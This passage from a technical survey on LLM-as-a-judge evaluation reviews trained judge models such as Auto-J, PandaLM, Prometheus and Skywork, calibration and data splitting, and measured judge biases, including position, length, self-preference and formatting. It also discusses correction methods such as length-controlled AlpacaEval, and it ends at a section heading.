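Filtering can also remove the share of votes each answer received. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, trained Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter judge, on preference labels from public datasets of human choices. They had GPT-4 compare the same answers and write critiques, then discarded every comparison on which GPT-4 disagreed with the human label. If GPT-4 picks A in the handwriting example, the filter keeps the seven votes for A and discards the three for B, so the preference looks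 unanimous. This is a sensible way to get critiques that match the labels, but every remaining label is also a GPT-4 verdict, so Auto-J is less purely a model of human choices than its human-labeled data suggests.

### Whose preference the judge learns

Auto-J was trained on only 3,436 comparisons across 58 kinds of task, plus 960 single answers that GPT-4 critiqued and graded. Other well-known judges were trained on far more data, but a model supplied the verdicts.

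In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) paired answers from five small models and had GPT-3.5 pick the better one in each pair. They removed verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped, which left 300,000 examples. For JudgeLM, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 score pairs of answers to 100,000 questions. They also trained on each pair in both orders to make the judge less sensitive to position, and sometimes included a reference answer so that the judge could work with or without one.

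Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, relied on GPT-4 even more. They wrote 50 scoring rubrics by hand, and GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 and wrote 20,000 instructions to go with them. It then wrote 100,000 responses, each meant to deserve a particular score from 1 to 5, along with feedback explaining that score. The training score is therefore the quality GPT-4 was aiming for, which is not quite the same as a judgment of the finished response. The advantage is that Prometheus can grade by a rubric the user supplies, such as whether an answer suits a child.

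These small judges learn from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their agreement with people depends partly on how well those larger models agree with people. Suppose a small judge matches the larger model on 90% of comparisons, and the larger model matches people on 70%. The small judge must then match people on between 60% and 80%. If its disagreements with the larger model are unrelated to whether that model matched people, its agreement with people is 66% (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Zhu and colleagues report that JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time and say this surpasses agreement between people. That result measures how well JudgeLM copies GPT-4, so its agreement with people needs a separate test.

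A judge trained to copy a teacher model can also pick up the teacher's bias toward its own writing. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two judges from Mistral-7B on Auto-J's comparisons, one with verdicts and explanations from GPT-4 and the other with verdicts and explanations from GPT-3.5. They tested both on a filtered version of OffsetBias, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges. In each pair, GPT-4 had written a deliberately flawed answer, for example one that went off topic or included false statements, and another model had written the better one. The table also gives results on human choices from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena.

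| Source of the training verdicts | OffsetBias (%) | MT-Bench (%) | Chatbot Arena (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Mistral-7B before judge training) | 32.2 | 57.1 | 46.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9 | 69.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4 | 18.2 | 70.0 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 71.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4, corrected with GPT-3.5 | 39.1 | 71.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4, corrected with Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 71.6 | 60.8 |

GPT-4's student did slightly better on ordinary comparisons but much worse when GPT-4 had written the bad answer. The 18.2% overstates the teacher's effect, because Mistral-7B scored well below the 50% expected from guessing even before it was trained as a judge. The 8.7-percentage-point gap between the two students is a fairer estimate.

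Liu and colleagues attribute the bias to both the verdicts and the explanations. To separate the two, they kept only the training examples on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had given the same verdict. The gap between the students narrowed to 5.0 points, and the remaining gap suggests that GPT-4's explanations contribute to the bias. But on a second training set, the gap grew from 6.1 points to 7.3. The evidence is therefore fairly consistent that the explanations matter, but mixed on the verdicts.

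Their remedy, AGDe-Judge, adds an assistant model that is not biased toward GPT-4's answers. The assistant judges the same pairs as GPT-4. Liu and colleagues train an auxiliary model on the cases where the two agree, then drop any example where this model does not favour GPT-4's choice by a large enough margin. The assistant then lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's explanation to account for them. The student trains on the corrected data.

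With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, accuracy on OffsetBias rose from 18.2% to 39.1%. Filtering the verdicts alone gave 27.4%, and rewriting the explanations alone gave 33.5%. The result depends heavily on how large a difference the filter requires. A cutoff of 5 gave 39.1%, while cutoffs of 0 and 10 gave 27.7% and 23.9%, so some of the gain may come from a lucky choice of cutoff. Using Qwen2.5-7B as the only teacher gave 36.0%, almost as much as the full procedure with Qwen as the assistant, though the full procedure did better on the Arena votes. Someone training a judge to compare GPT-4's answers with other models' should probably start by choosing a different teacher or using human votes.

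### Splitting the data

A judge's accuracy on its own training data is a poor measure of how well it will predict human preferences on new prompts, and test accuracy can be almost as poor a measure if the training and test sets share prompts. MT-Bench's human judgments cover about 3,300 pairs of answers but only 80 prompts, or roughly 41 pairs per prompt. If a researcher splits the pairs at random, nearly every test prompt will also appear in training, often with some of the same answers. All the comparisons for a prompt and any reworded copies of it should therefore go on the same side of the split.

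Splitting by prompt gives an in-domain test. Testing the judge out of domain also requires holding out a whole source, such as one website's votes, one group of annotators, or all the answers from one model. Wang and colleagues tested PandaLM on prompts from a different collection, but the answers came from the same five models as in training, so the test can't show how well PandaLM judges answers from a stronger model.

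Sometimes the judge has to label the very comparisons it trained on. A researcher may have one vote on each of 10,000 comparisons, for instance, and want an estimate of the average preference for every one. A judge that has memorised the votes would simply return them, giving 0% or 100% where the true share is 70%. Cross-fitting avoids this:

1. Divide the comparisons into five groups of about 2,000, keeping each prompt within one group.
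2. Train a judge on four of the groups and use it to label the fifth.
3. Repeat this until each group has labels from a judge that never saw its votes.

Cross-fitting takes five training runs instead of one, which is usually practical for a model of PairRM's size. Each judge also learns from only 80% of the data, so it may be slightly weaker than one trained on all of it. Cross-fitting removes the effect of memorised votes but not a bias present throughout the dataset. If every annotator favours long answers, all five judges will learn to favour them too.

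### Checking the probabilities

Accuracy measures only whether the judge picked the right side. In the handwriting example, a judge that predicts 70% for A and one that predicts 99% are equally accurate, but the second judge's loss on the ten votes is more than twice as high. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match the votes, so that A gets about 70% of the votes on comparisons where the judge predicts 70% for A.

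To check this, a researcher groups held-out comparisons by predicted probability and calculates the share of votes for A in each group. One vote per comparison is enough. With 400 comparisons in a group, the measured share has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points when the true share is 70%. The test data must include the comparisons on which people disagree. Wang and colleagues removed the most divisive ones from PandaLM's test set, reducing it from about 2,500 comparisons to 1,000. This gives cleaner labels for measuring accuracy, but researchers can't use the remaining comparisons to test whether a judge recognises when people are closely divided.

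Overconfidence is often easy to reduce. If a reward model predicts 99% wherever 70% of voters prefer an answer, its score differences are about 4.6 when they should be 0.85. Dividing every difference by 5.4 fixes this without changing which answer scores higher. The researcher chooses the divisor that gives the lowest log loss on held-out votes, then checks it on a separate set of votes. A single divisor can still leave the judge overconfident on one data source and underconfident on another, so each source needs its own check.

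Calibration alone does not make a judge useful. If the answers appear in random order, a judge that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but never indicates which answer is better. Log loss penalises both poor calibration and uninformative predictions, so it is a good single measure when the probabilities matter. Accuracy is still useful because it is easier to interpret.

### Specialists with 400 million parameters

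In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) tested newer encoders no larger than PairRM. They read both answers together, so they are pairwise encoders despite the paper's title. The model receives an instruction such as "Which response is safer?", the two answers, and a closing sentence that names the better choice as 0 or 1, with the number left blank. The probabilities it gives the two numbers for that blank are its preference. Encoders like these are first trained to fill in missing words, so the judging task resembles their original training. Pan found that this worked much better than the usual approach of adding a new output layer.

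Pan trained separate specialist models for chat, reasoning and safety, and one model on all the data. For some models, most of the lower layers stayed fixed to preserve what they had learned about language. The reasoning specialists were also trained with DoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of pairs of answers in which one is known to be better.

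| Model | Chat (%) | Reasoning (%) | Safety (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400 million parameters each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One model for everything, 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Three specialists, 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The 400-million-parameter specialist matched a reward model 175 times its size on reasoning. Pan acknowledges that the comparison somewhat favours the specialist, which was given both answers together, while the official RewardBench procedure has reward models score each answer separately. Chat was the specialist's weakest area, although extra training on conversations raised that score to 83.9%. This weakness is a drawback for predicting everyday preferences, because taste matters most in chat.

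The specialists' overall score also depends on each prompt reaching the right specialist. RewardBench sorts its prompts into categories, but users' requests arrive unlabeled. Pan tried to merge the specialists into one general judge by averaging their parameters, but the merged model did not perform well across all three areas. A single model trained on all the data scored 10.8 points lower overall than the specialists. A shortage of chat data doesn't explain its low chat score, because it trained on all the chat specialist's data, which made up about 65% of the total.

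Small size alone may not be the obstacle. The smallest model in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a general reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 85.2% on RewardBench. It is 50% larger than Pan's bigger encoder and has a different design, but it was also trained on 26 million pairs, compared with about 280,000 for Pan's general model.

### How Skywork trained its reward models

The Skywork series, released in July 2025, consists of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. All use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so the main difference from earlier reward models is the data. The team gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

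The selection began with eight rounds covering about a million pairs. Human annotators checked some of the labels, and language models labelled the rest. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. They then retrieved new pairs similar to those it got wrong or predicted with low confidence. Each error brought in up to eight new pairs. A correct prediction with probability p brought in 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a prediction of 60% added four pairs and one of 90% added one. Language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in their prompts as examples.

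The next stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. The team kept a pair if the preference of the best reward model from the earlier rounds matched the existing label, and otherwise had language models judge it again. They also filtered pairs with a reward model trained only on human-checked labels. This removes mistakes efficiently, but like Auto-J's filter, it also tends to remove minority votes. The resulting probabilities may therefore be too extreme to serve as estimates of average preference, and they need a calibration check before being used that way.

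In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered preference pairs did not improve the starting model. By contrast, about 290,000 selected pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Human checking made the largest difference in the team's experiments on the first round. Filtering with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering with human annotators raised it by 2.3. Adding human-checked examples to the language models' prompt raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using the models without them.

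The gain also depended on how annotators worked. Their labels added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 points when they also had machine-written notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines, run code and consult AI assistants. Labels made with those tools are closer to researched verdicts than to spontaneous preferences. It makes sense that research helps, since several of the benchmarks test whether an answer is correct. Someone who wants to predict what ordinary users will pick may do better with those users' unaided votes, even if the resulting judge scores lower on such benchmarks.

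The choice of starting model also made a large difference. With Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2 at 1.7 billion and 79.3 at 8 billion. The version built on Meta's Llama 3.1, also with 8 billion parameters and trained on the same pairs, scored 85.8. An experimental version, which also used discarded pairs with their labels reversed, scored 88.6. The smallest model had particular trouble with prompts that have several equally good answers. It scored 34.0 on that part of RewardBench 2, compared with 72.9 for the largest Qwen3 version.

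Arena's AutoEval is closer to the log-loss method than Skywork's models are, because its reward model was trained on votes from the same population whose preferences it is meant to predict.

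## Using GPT-4 or a newer model as the judge, and the known errors

Anyone who uses an LLM judge has to choose a prompt, a format and a rule for contradictory verdicts, and these choices can change the result.

### Running the judge

Besides pairwise comparison, Zheng and colleagues described single-answer grading, in which the model grades each answer out of ten and researchers compare the grades. Either prompt can include a reference answer, which helps when a question has a correct solution. Pairwise comparison is better at detecting small differences, but comparing every pair of 12 systems takes 66 verdicts per prompt, while single-answer grading takes 12 grades. Single grades produce more ties, however, and probably shift more when the judge model changes.

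A pairwise judge should normally see each pair twice, once in each order. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, a system wins only if the judge picks it both times, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. Showing each pair once in random order requires half as many judgments. Neither system then gains from its position over a large test, although any single verdict may still depend on the order.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) separately counts the four possible outcomes when a judge that can declare ties sees a pair in both orders. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, the judge picks the same winner twice on 60, declares a tie twice on 10, declares a tie only once on 12, and picks a different winner each time on 18. It is consistent on 70 pairs but names a consistent winner on only 60. A prompt that encourages ties can reduce reversals without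 producing more consistent winners, so the number of consistent winners is worth reporting too.

### The study that established the practice

MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered the questions. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on pairs of these answers, and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs in both orders.

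GPT-4 agreed with these experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, but both figures cover only the cases in which both sides named a winner. For the first question of each pair, GPT-4 and the experts both named a winner in 859 of 1,343 cases, or 64%. When GPT-4 contradicted itself, its verdict counted as a tie, so the 85% excludes those cases too. With every verdict included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 63% of the time. Guessing among the three outcomes would give 33%.

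Leaving out ties can hide differences between judges. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 matched the voter in 87% of cases without ties, Claude in 84% and GPT-3.5 in 83%. With ties included, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. GPT-4's lead grew because Claude and GPT-3.5 named a consistent winner less often.

Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched systems to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. When one system is much better, people mostly agree on which answer they prefer, so the highest agreement a judge can reach is also higher. A judge that performs well when comparing GPT-4 with LLaMA-13B may therefore be much less reliable when comparing two versions of the same model, which developers often need to do.

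When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's verdict. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. Some of them may have been correcting a mistake, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people who had not made one.

Direct Preference Optimization, the paper that introduced the DPO training method described earlier, checked GPT-4's judgments against people's before relying on them. Both people and GPT-4 compared summaries of Reddit posts from three systems with summaries from the same rival. People preferred the three systems to the rival 58%, 43% and 17% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred them 54%, 32% and 12% of the time. GPT-4 put the systems in the same order but understated the middle one's win rate by 11 points. It agreed with people 67%, 79% and 85% of the time. People agreed with each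 other 65% of the time on the first system and 87% on the third, but there were too few votes to measure this for the second. A judge can therefore agree with people about as often as they agree with each other and still get a win rate noticeably wrong.

### Position bias

To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. This is a hard test because even a slight bias can decide a close comparison. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, favoured the answer shown first on 30% and favoured the one shown second on 5%. Claude-v1 was consistent on only 24% and favoured the answer shown first on 75%.

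Newer judges also change their verdicts, sometimes more often than GPT-4 did on those near-identical answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on two sets of long answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* had four judges compare summaries without allowing ties. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on pairs from Chatbot Arena.

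| Judge | Material | Verdict changes with the order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Two similar answers from GPT-3.5 | 35 |
| GPT-5.2 | Long answers, two datasets | 46.0 and 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries, no ties allowed | 53 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries, no ties allowed | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Chatbot Arena pairs | 12.6 |

The rows use different material, so they do not rank the judges.

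Some researchers report a different measure, the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to the first answer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges this way on MT-Bench. The distance was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B, a small open model. A judge with a low figure can still give unreliable verdicts, because favouring the first answer on some pairs and the second on others cancels out in the average. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning for several models, including GPT-5.4, so those results may not match normal use.

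The direction of position bias can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order of the news summaries affected the same model's verdict on 329 comparisons, and it favoured the second summary on 83% of them. A correction based on one dataset could therefore make results worse on another.

The order of the options can also determine whether a judge detects a serious error. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges chose between a machine-learning research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 often picked the sound design in one order but not the other. In 92.0% of those cases, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw, so it was evidently able to find the problem but did not act on it when the order was reversed.

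Testing a judge on two identical answers can miss position bias. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges always declared a tie between identical plain texts, but some judges' verdicts depended on the order of the answers when only one answer had citation-like formatting. The test should use the same kind of pairs as the real evaluation.

Judging each pair in both orders keeps position from favoring either system overall, but doubles the cost. Contradictory verdicts still don't reveal a preference, and at GPT-5.2's rates about half the pairs would become ties. In Zheng and colleagues' test, adding three example judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. They did not establish whether the verdicts also became more accurate.

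### Length bias

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 reworded each list without adding information, and the researchers put the new version before the original, so each answer repeated its list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 8.7%, or two of the 23.

Few people would prefer an answer that repeats itself, so a judge that does is clearly making an error. A preference for extra explanation is harder to classify as an error because people often like it too. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini always preferred an answer with impressive-sounding elaboration to a plain one with the same content. The model marked down obvious filler, so a test that used only filler would have missed this preference.

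Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdicts on MT-Bench (below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including GPT-4o-mini). This is encouraging for ordinary comparisons, but they used one prompt and did not hold answer quality constant. A judge that favours length can still show a raw correlation near zero if something else about the longer answers counts against them.

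The best-known correction comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. The original AlpacaEval leaderboard did not adjust for length because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers. Developers could then raise their scores by making their models wordier. The correction fits a formula to the judge's verdicts on each system against a fixed baseline system:

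P(system wins) = logistic(system + φ · tanh(d) + instruction)

The system term measures how much better the system is than the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for prompts that are unusually easy or hard for the baseline. The length difference, d, is measured in standard deviations, and the tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. The coefficient φ is the strength of the length effect. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average over all prompts.

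Suppose two systems are equally good, but one writes answers that are one standard deviation longer. If the length coefficient φ is 0.8, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, and the system with longer answers wins 65% of the time. Setting the length term to zero returns its win rate to 50%.

The correction greatly reduced the benefit of verbosity. Before it, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 22.9% against its own normal answers when it was told to be concise, and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, the win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the increase just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

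Developers can exploit the correction too. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The formula attributed most of the losses to short length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

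### When removing a length effect makes the judge worse

Xu and colleagues identified a more basic problem with corrections of this kind. Consider a Bradley-Terry model in which each answer has a quality q and a length x, and k is the judge's preference for the first position. The log-odds that the judge picks A, shown first, over B are

q(A) − q(B) + c · (x(A) − x(B)) + k

The coefficient c is the length bias that the researcher wants to remove. If x is 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones, adding one point to the quality of every long answer and subtracting one from c leaves every predicted verdict the same. The two changes cancel when a long answer is compared with a short one, and neither has any effect when both answers have the same length.

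The judge's comparisons therefore can't show whether long answers win because they are better or because the judge favours length. Xu and colleagues confirmed on 48 sets of real verdicts that more data does not help, since even 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about c. Position bias can be separated from quality because the same two answers can appear in both orders.

The software still returns a value for c, but that value comes from an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. AlpacaEval's formula avoids the exact problem by estimating one quality per system instead of one per answer. But it has to assume that, after allowing for the difficulty of the prompt, when a system's longer answers win more often, it isn't because they are better. Shortening the answers exploited this assumption.

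The correction helps when the assumption is roughly true. On LLMBar, a benchmark that includes pairs in which the worse answer looks more attractive, adjusting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86% on one subset. The adjustment learned from those labels, so this result shows what a correction can achieve with human guidance. In a separate test without such guidance, the correction helped five cheaper judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers. That test was designed so that length and quality were unrelated, and most of the stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all the best answers without the correction.

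On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human quality scores, people scored longer summaries higher. The length correction removed part of what they valued, and the share of the best summaries it found fell from 0.52 to 0.43. The share also fell on Nectar, a set of chat answers, from 0.58 to 0.52, but GPT-4 produced the reference ranking there.

Xu and colleagues suggest collecting a small set of trusted labels and applying the correction only if it agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more labels, this rule never led to a harmful correction in 6,000 simulated decisions at each label count. However, the simulations covered only 60 sets of answers, so an error rate of up to 6% per set is still plausible. The rule also missed many useful corrections, accepting 34% of them with ten labels and 59% with 40.

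Another option is to write each answer in a short and a long version with the same content. Quality then cancels when the judge compares the two, so the comparison measures c directly. But c is only the judge's preference for length, which people may share. To estimate average human preference, a researcher still needs human votes to measure how far the judge's preference for length differs from people's.

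### Preference for the judge's own text

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher when Claude-v1 was the judge. They considered this inconclusive evidence of self-preference, because the two judges also favoured some other models and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

Later work suggests that many measurements exaggerate self-preference. A judge that can't tell which answer is right will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance, and a simple count includes these picks as self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies with a control for this uncertainty. On average, the uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results that had shown self-preference were no longer statistically significant.

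There is still some evidence that models favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. The study compared each model's rankings with those of other models rather than doctors, so part of the gap may come from different standards. A model with unusual standards would probably write answers that meet them and also rank those answers highly.

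Labels alone can produce self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models score selections instead of written answers, which removed writing style as a clue. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

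Hiding model names is an easy precaution, but judges can sometimes recognise their own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference with a ratio that equals 1 when there is none. On coding tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own. Judges may instead favour any text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on coding tasks but only 1.03 on health questions, so predictability does not seem to explain the whole effect.

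The safest choice is a judge unrelated to any of the systems being compared, or several judges from different developers. When Dubois and colleagues tried three judges on the same five models, Mistral Large gave itself a corrected win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%. All three judges still ranked the models in the same order, but a bias of that size could easily reverse the order of two closely matched systems.

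### Answers that are hard to check

Judges can also miss factual or mathematical errors. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, each in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments, including on problems it could solve on its own. Asking it to work out the solution before judging reduced the failures to six, but it often copied a mistake from the answers it was judging. Having it solve each problem separately and then giving it that solution as a reference reduced the failures to three.

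*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test, with 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so writing style gives a judge little help in telling them apart.

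JudgeBench shows a judge each pair of answers in both orders and gives credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with a detailed prompt, and the best model at the time, o3-mini, scored 80.9%. Auto-J scored 36.6% and JudgeLM-7B scored 25.1%. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, so a score below 50% does not necessarily mean that a judge tends to choose the wrong answer.

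Models were about as good at judging these answers as at producing them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the problems and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems. Judging was generally easier than solving in maths and harder in coding.

Current models have largely overcome this weakness on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues measured scores of 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o under the same procedure. Agreement with people on MT-Bench hardly changed, at 84.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 84.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.2% for GPT-4o. Since people disagree about many of these answers, even a judge that is much better at finding errors can't match their votes much more often. JudgeBench scores are useful for choosing a judge of correctness, but they are little help in estimating how well it predicts preferences.

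Norman and colleagues also report agreement on MT-Bench as Cohen's kappa, which is 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They attribute the gap between this and the 84.9% agreement rate to chance agreement, but most of it probably comes from ties, which the percentage leaves out. With three equally likely outcomes, correcting for chance would only reduce 84.9% agreement to a kappa of about 0.77.

### Formatting, false citations and other surface features

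*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures twelve biases with a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. Besides length and position, the benchmark covers citations, attractive formatting, a confident tone, flattery, emotional tone, concrete detail, claims about what most people prefer, a phrase suggesting that the second answer corrects the first, and statements of the writer's gender or race.

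The researchers started with pairs of answers that people had compared. For most of the style biases, a model rewrote the worse answer to add the feature and the better answer to remove it. A stronger model then discarded pairs in which the better answer no longer seemed better. The table gives the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong.

| Judge | Length (%) | Formatting (%) | Claimed majority (%) | Position (%) | All applicable biases (%) |
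|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 19.5 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 43.6 | 52.8 | 35.2 |
| Auto-J | 73.8 | 61.9 | 31.6 | 15.5 | 38.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8 billion) | 15.5 | 20.4 | n/a | n/a | 11.4 |

These figures overstate the systematic effect for the stronger judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Many of the changes were probably due to instability or a reaction against the added feature. GPT-3.5 changed 1,087 verdicts for the worse and 118 for the better, which is clear evidence of bias.

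People did not vote on the rewritten answers. Some people might also have switched to the better-formatted answer, and a judge that switched with them would predict their preference correctly. The benchmark measures how easily style can change a judge's choice despite the original difference in quality, which matters more for finding the best answer than for predicting votes.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on examples of these biases. The share of its verdicts that changed fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the bias examples reduced it to 20.7%. Adding the examples slightly lowered accuracy on all four general benchmarks, most on JudgeBench, where it fell from 53.4% to 49.7%.

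Users can't usually retrain a closed model, but they can change its instructions. Yin and colleagues tested two such changes on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4. One adds a warning about a specific bias to the prompt. The other, self-debiasing, has the judge give a verdict, check it for that bias and decide again. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, measured as the share of consistent verdicts for position bias and as accuracy for the other biases.

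| Bias | Ordinary prompt (%) | Warning (%) | Self-debiasing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| Position | 87.4 | 85.6 | 91.8 |
| False citations and authority | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| Formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |

Self-debiasing improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was position bias in gpt-oss-120b, where consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. The weakest judge often gained the most. For example, Gemma 4 rose from 76.4% to 91.6% on length.

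Warnings worked better than self-debiasing against false authority for all three judges. Of the 106 cases that Claude Opus 4.6 first got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-debiasing corrected 28. During the self-debiasing check, the model typically recognised that the citation was invented but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

Naming the bias sometimes matters. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to check for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on length rose only to 94.8%, although its consistency on position reached 93.2%. Most of the tests, including those for length and false authority, used questions with a known correct answer. The study did not establish whether the same instructions bring a judge closer to people's preferences on matters of taste. A warning against length could do the same harm as the correction did on SummEval.

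### Prompt wording and model updates

The human check in the DPO paper also shows how much a prompt's wording can matter. In their final prompt, the researchers asked GPT-4 which summary covered the important points without unnecessary detail. An earlier prompt did not mention conciseness, and with it GPT-4 picked longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. The system trained with DPO won 47% of its comparisons under the earlier prompt and 54% under the final one, while people preferred it 58% of the time. The earlier prompt would therefore have reversed the conclusion about which system was better, even though GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly more often under that prompt on that comparison (70% against 67%).

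Comparing the judge's verdicts with human votes under several prompts can reveal such problems. The researcher should then test the chosen prompt on different votes, because the best of many prompts will look better than it is on the votes used to choose it. Publishing the prompt's exact wording lets others check the result.

A closed model can change even when the prompt stays the same. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update hosted models without notice, and they describe their own results as a snapshot of March and April 2026. They did not measure how much verdicts change over time. If a company withdraws a model, nobody can rerun an evaluation that used it as the judge.

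Researchers can limit the effect of model updates by recording the exact model version, saving every verdict, and rerunning a fixed set of comparisons at intervals to check for changes. A few different verdicts are normal, since repeat runs on MT-Bench had an average reliability of 0.94 even with randomness set to zero. If researchers have to replace a judge, the old and new judges should both score the same systems for a while, because win rates from different judges are not interchangeable. An open model that researchers store themselves avoids forced updates, although it may be a weaker judge.

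### A repeatable judge can still be wrong

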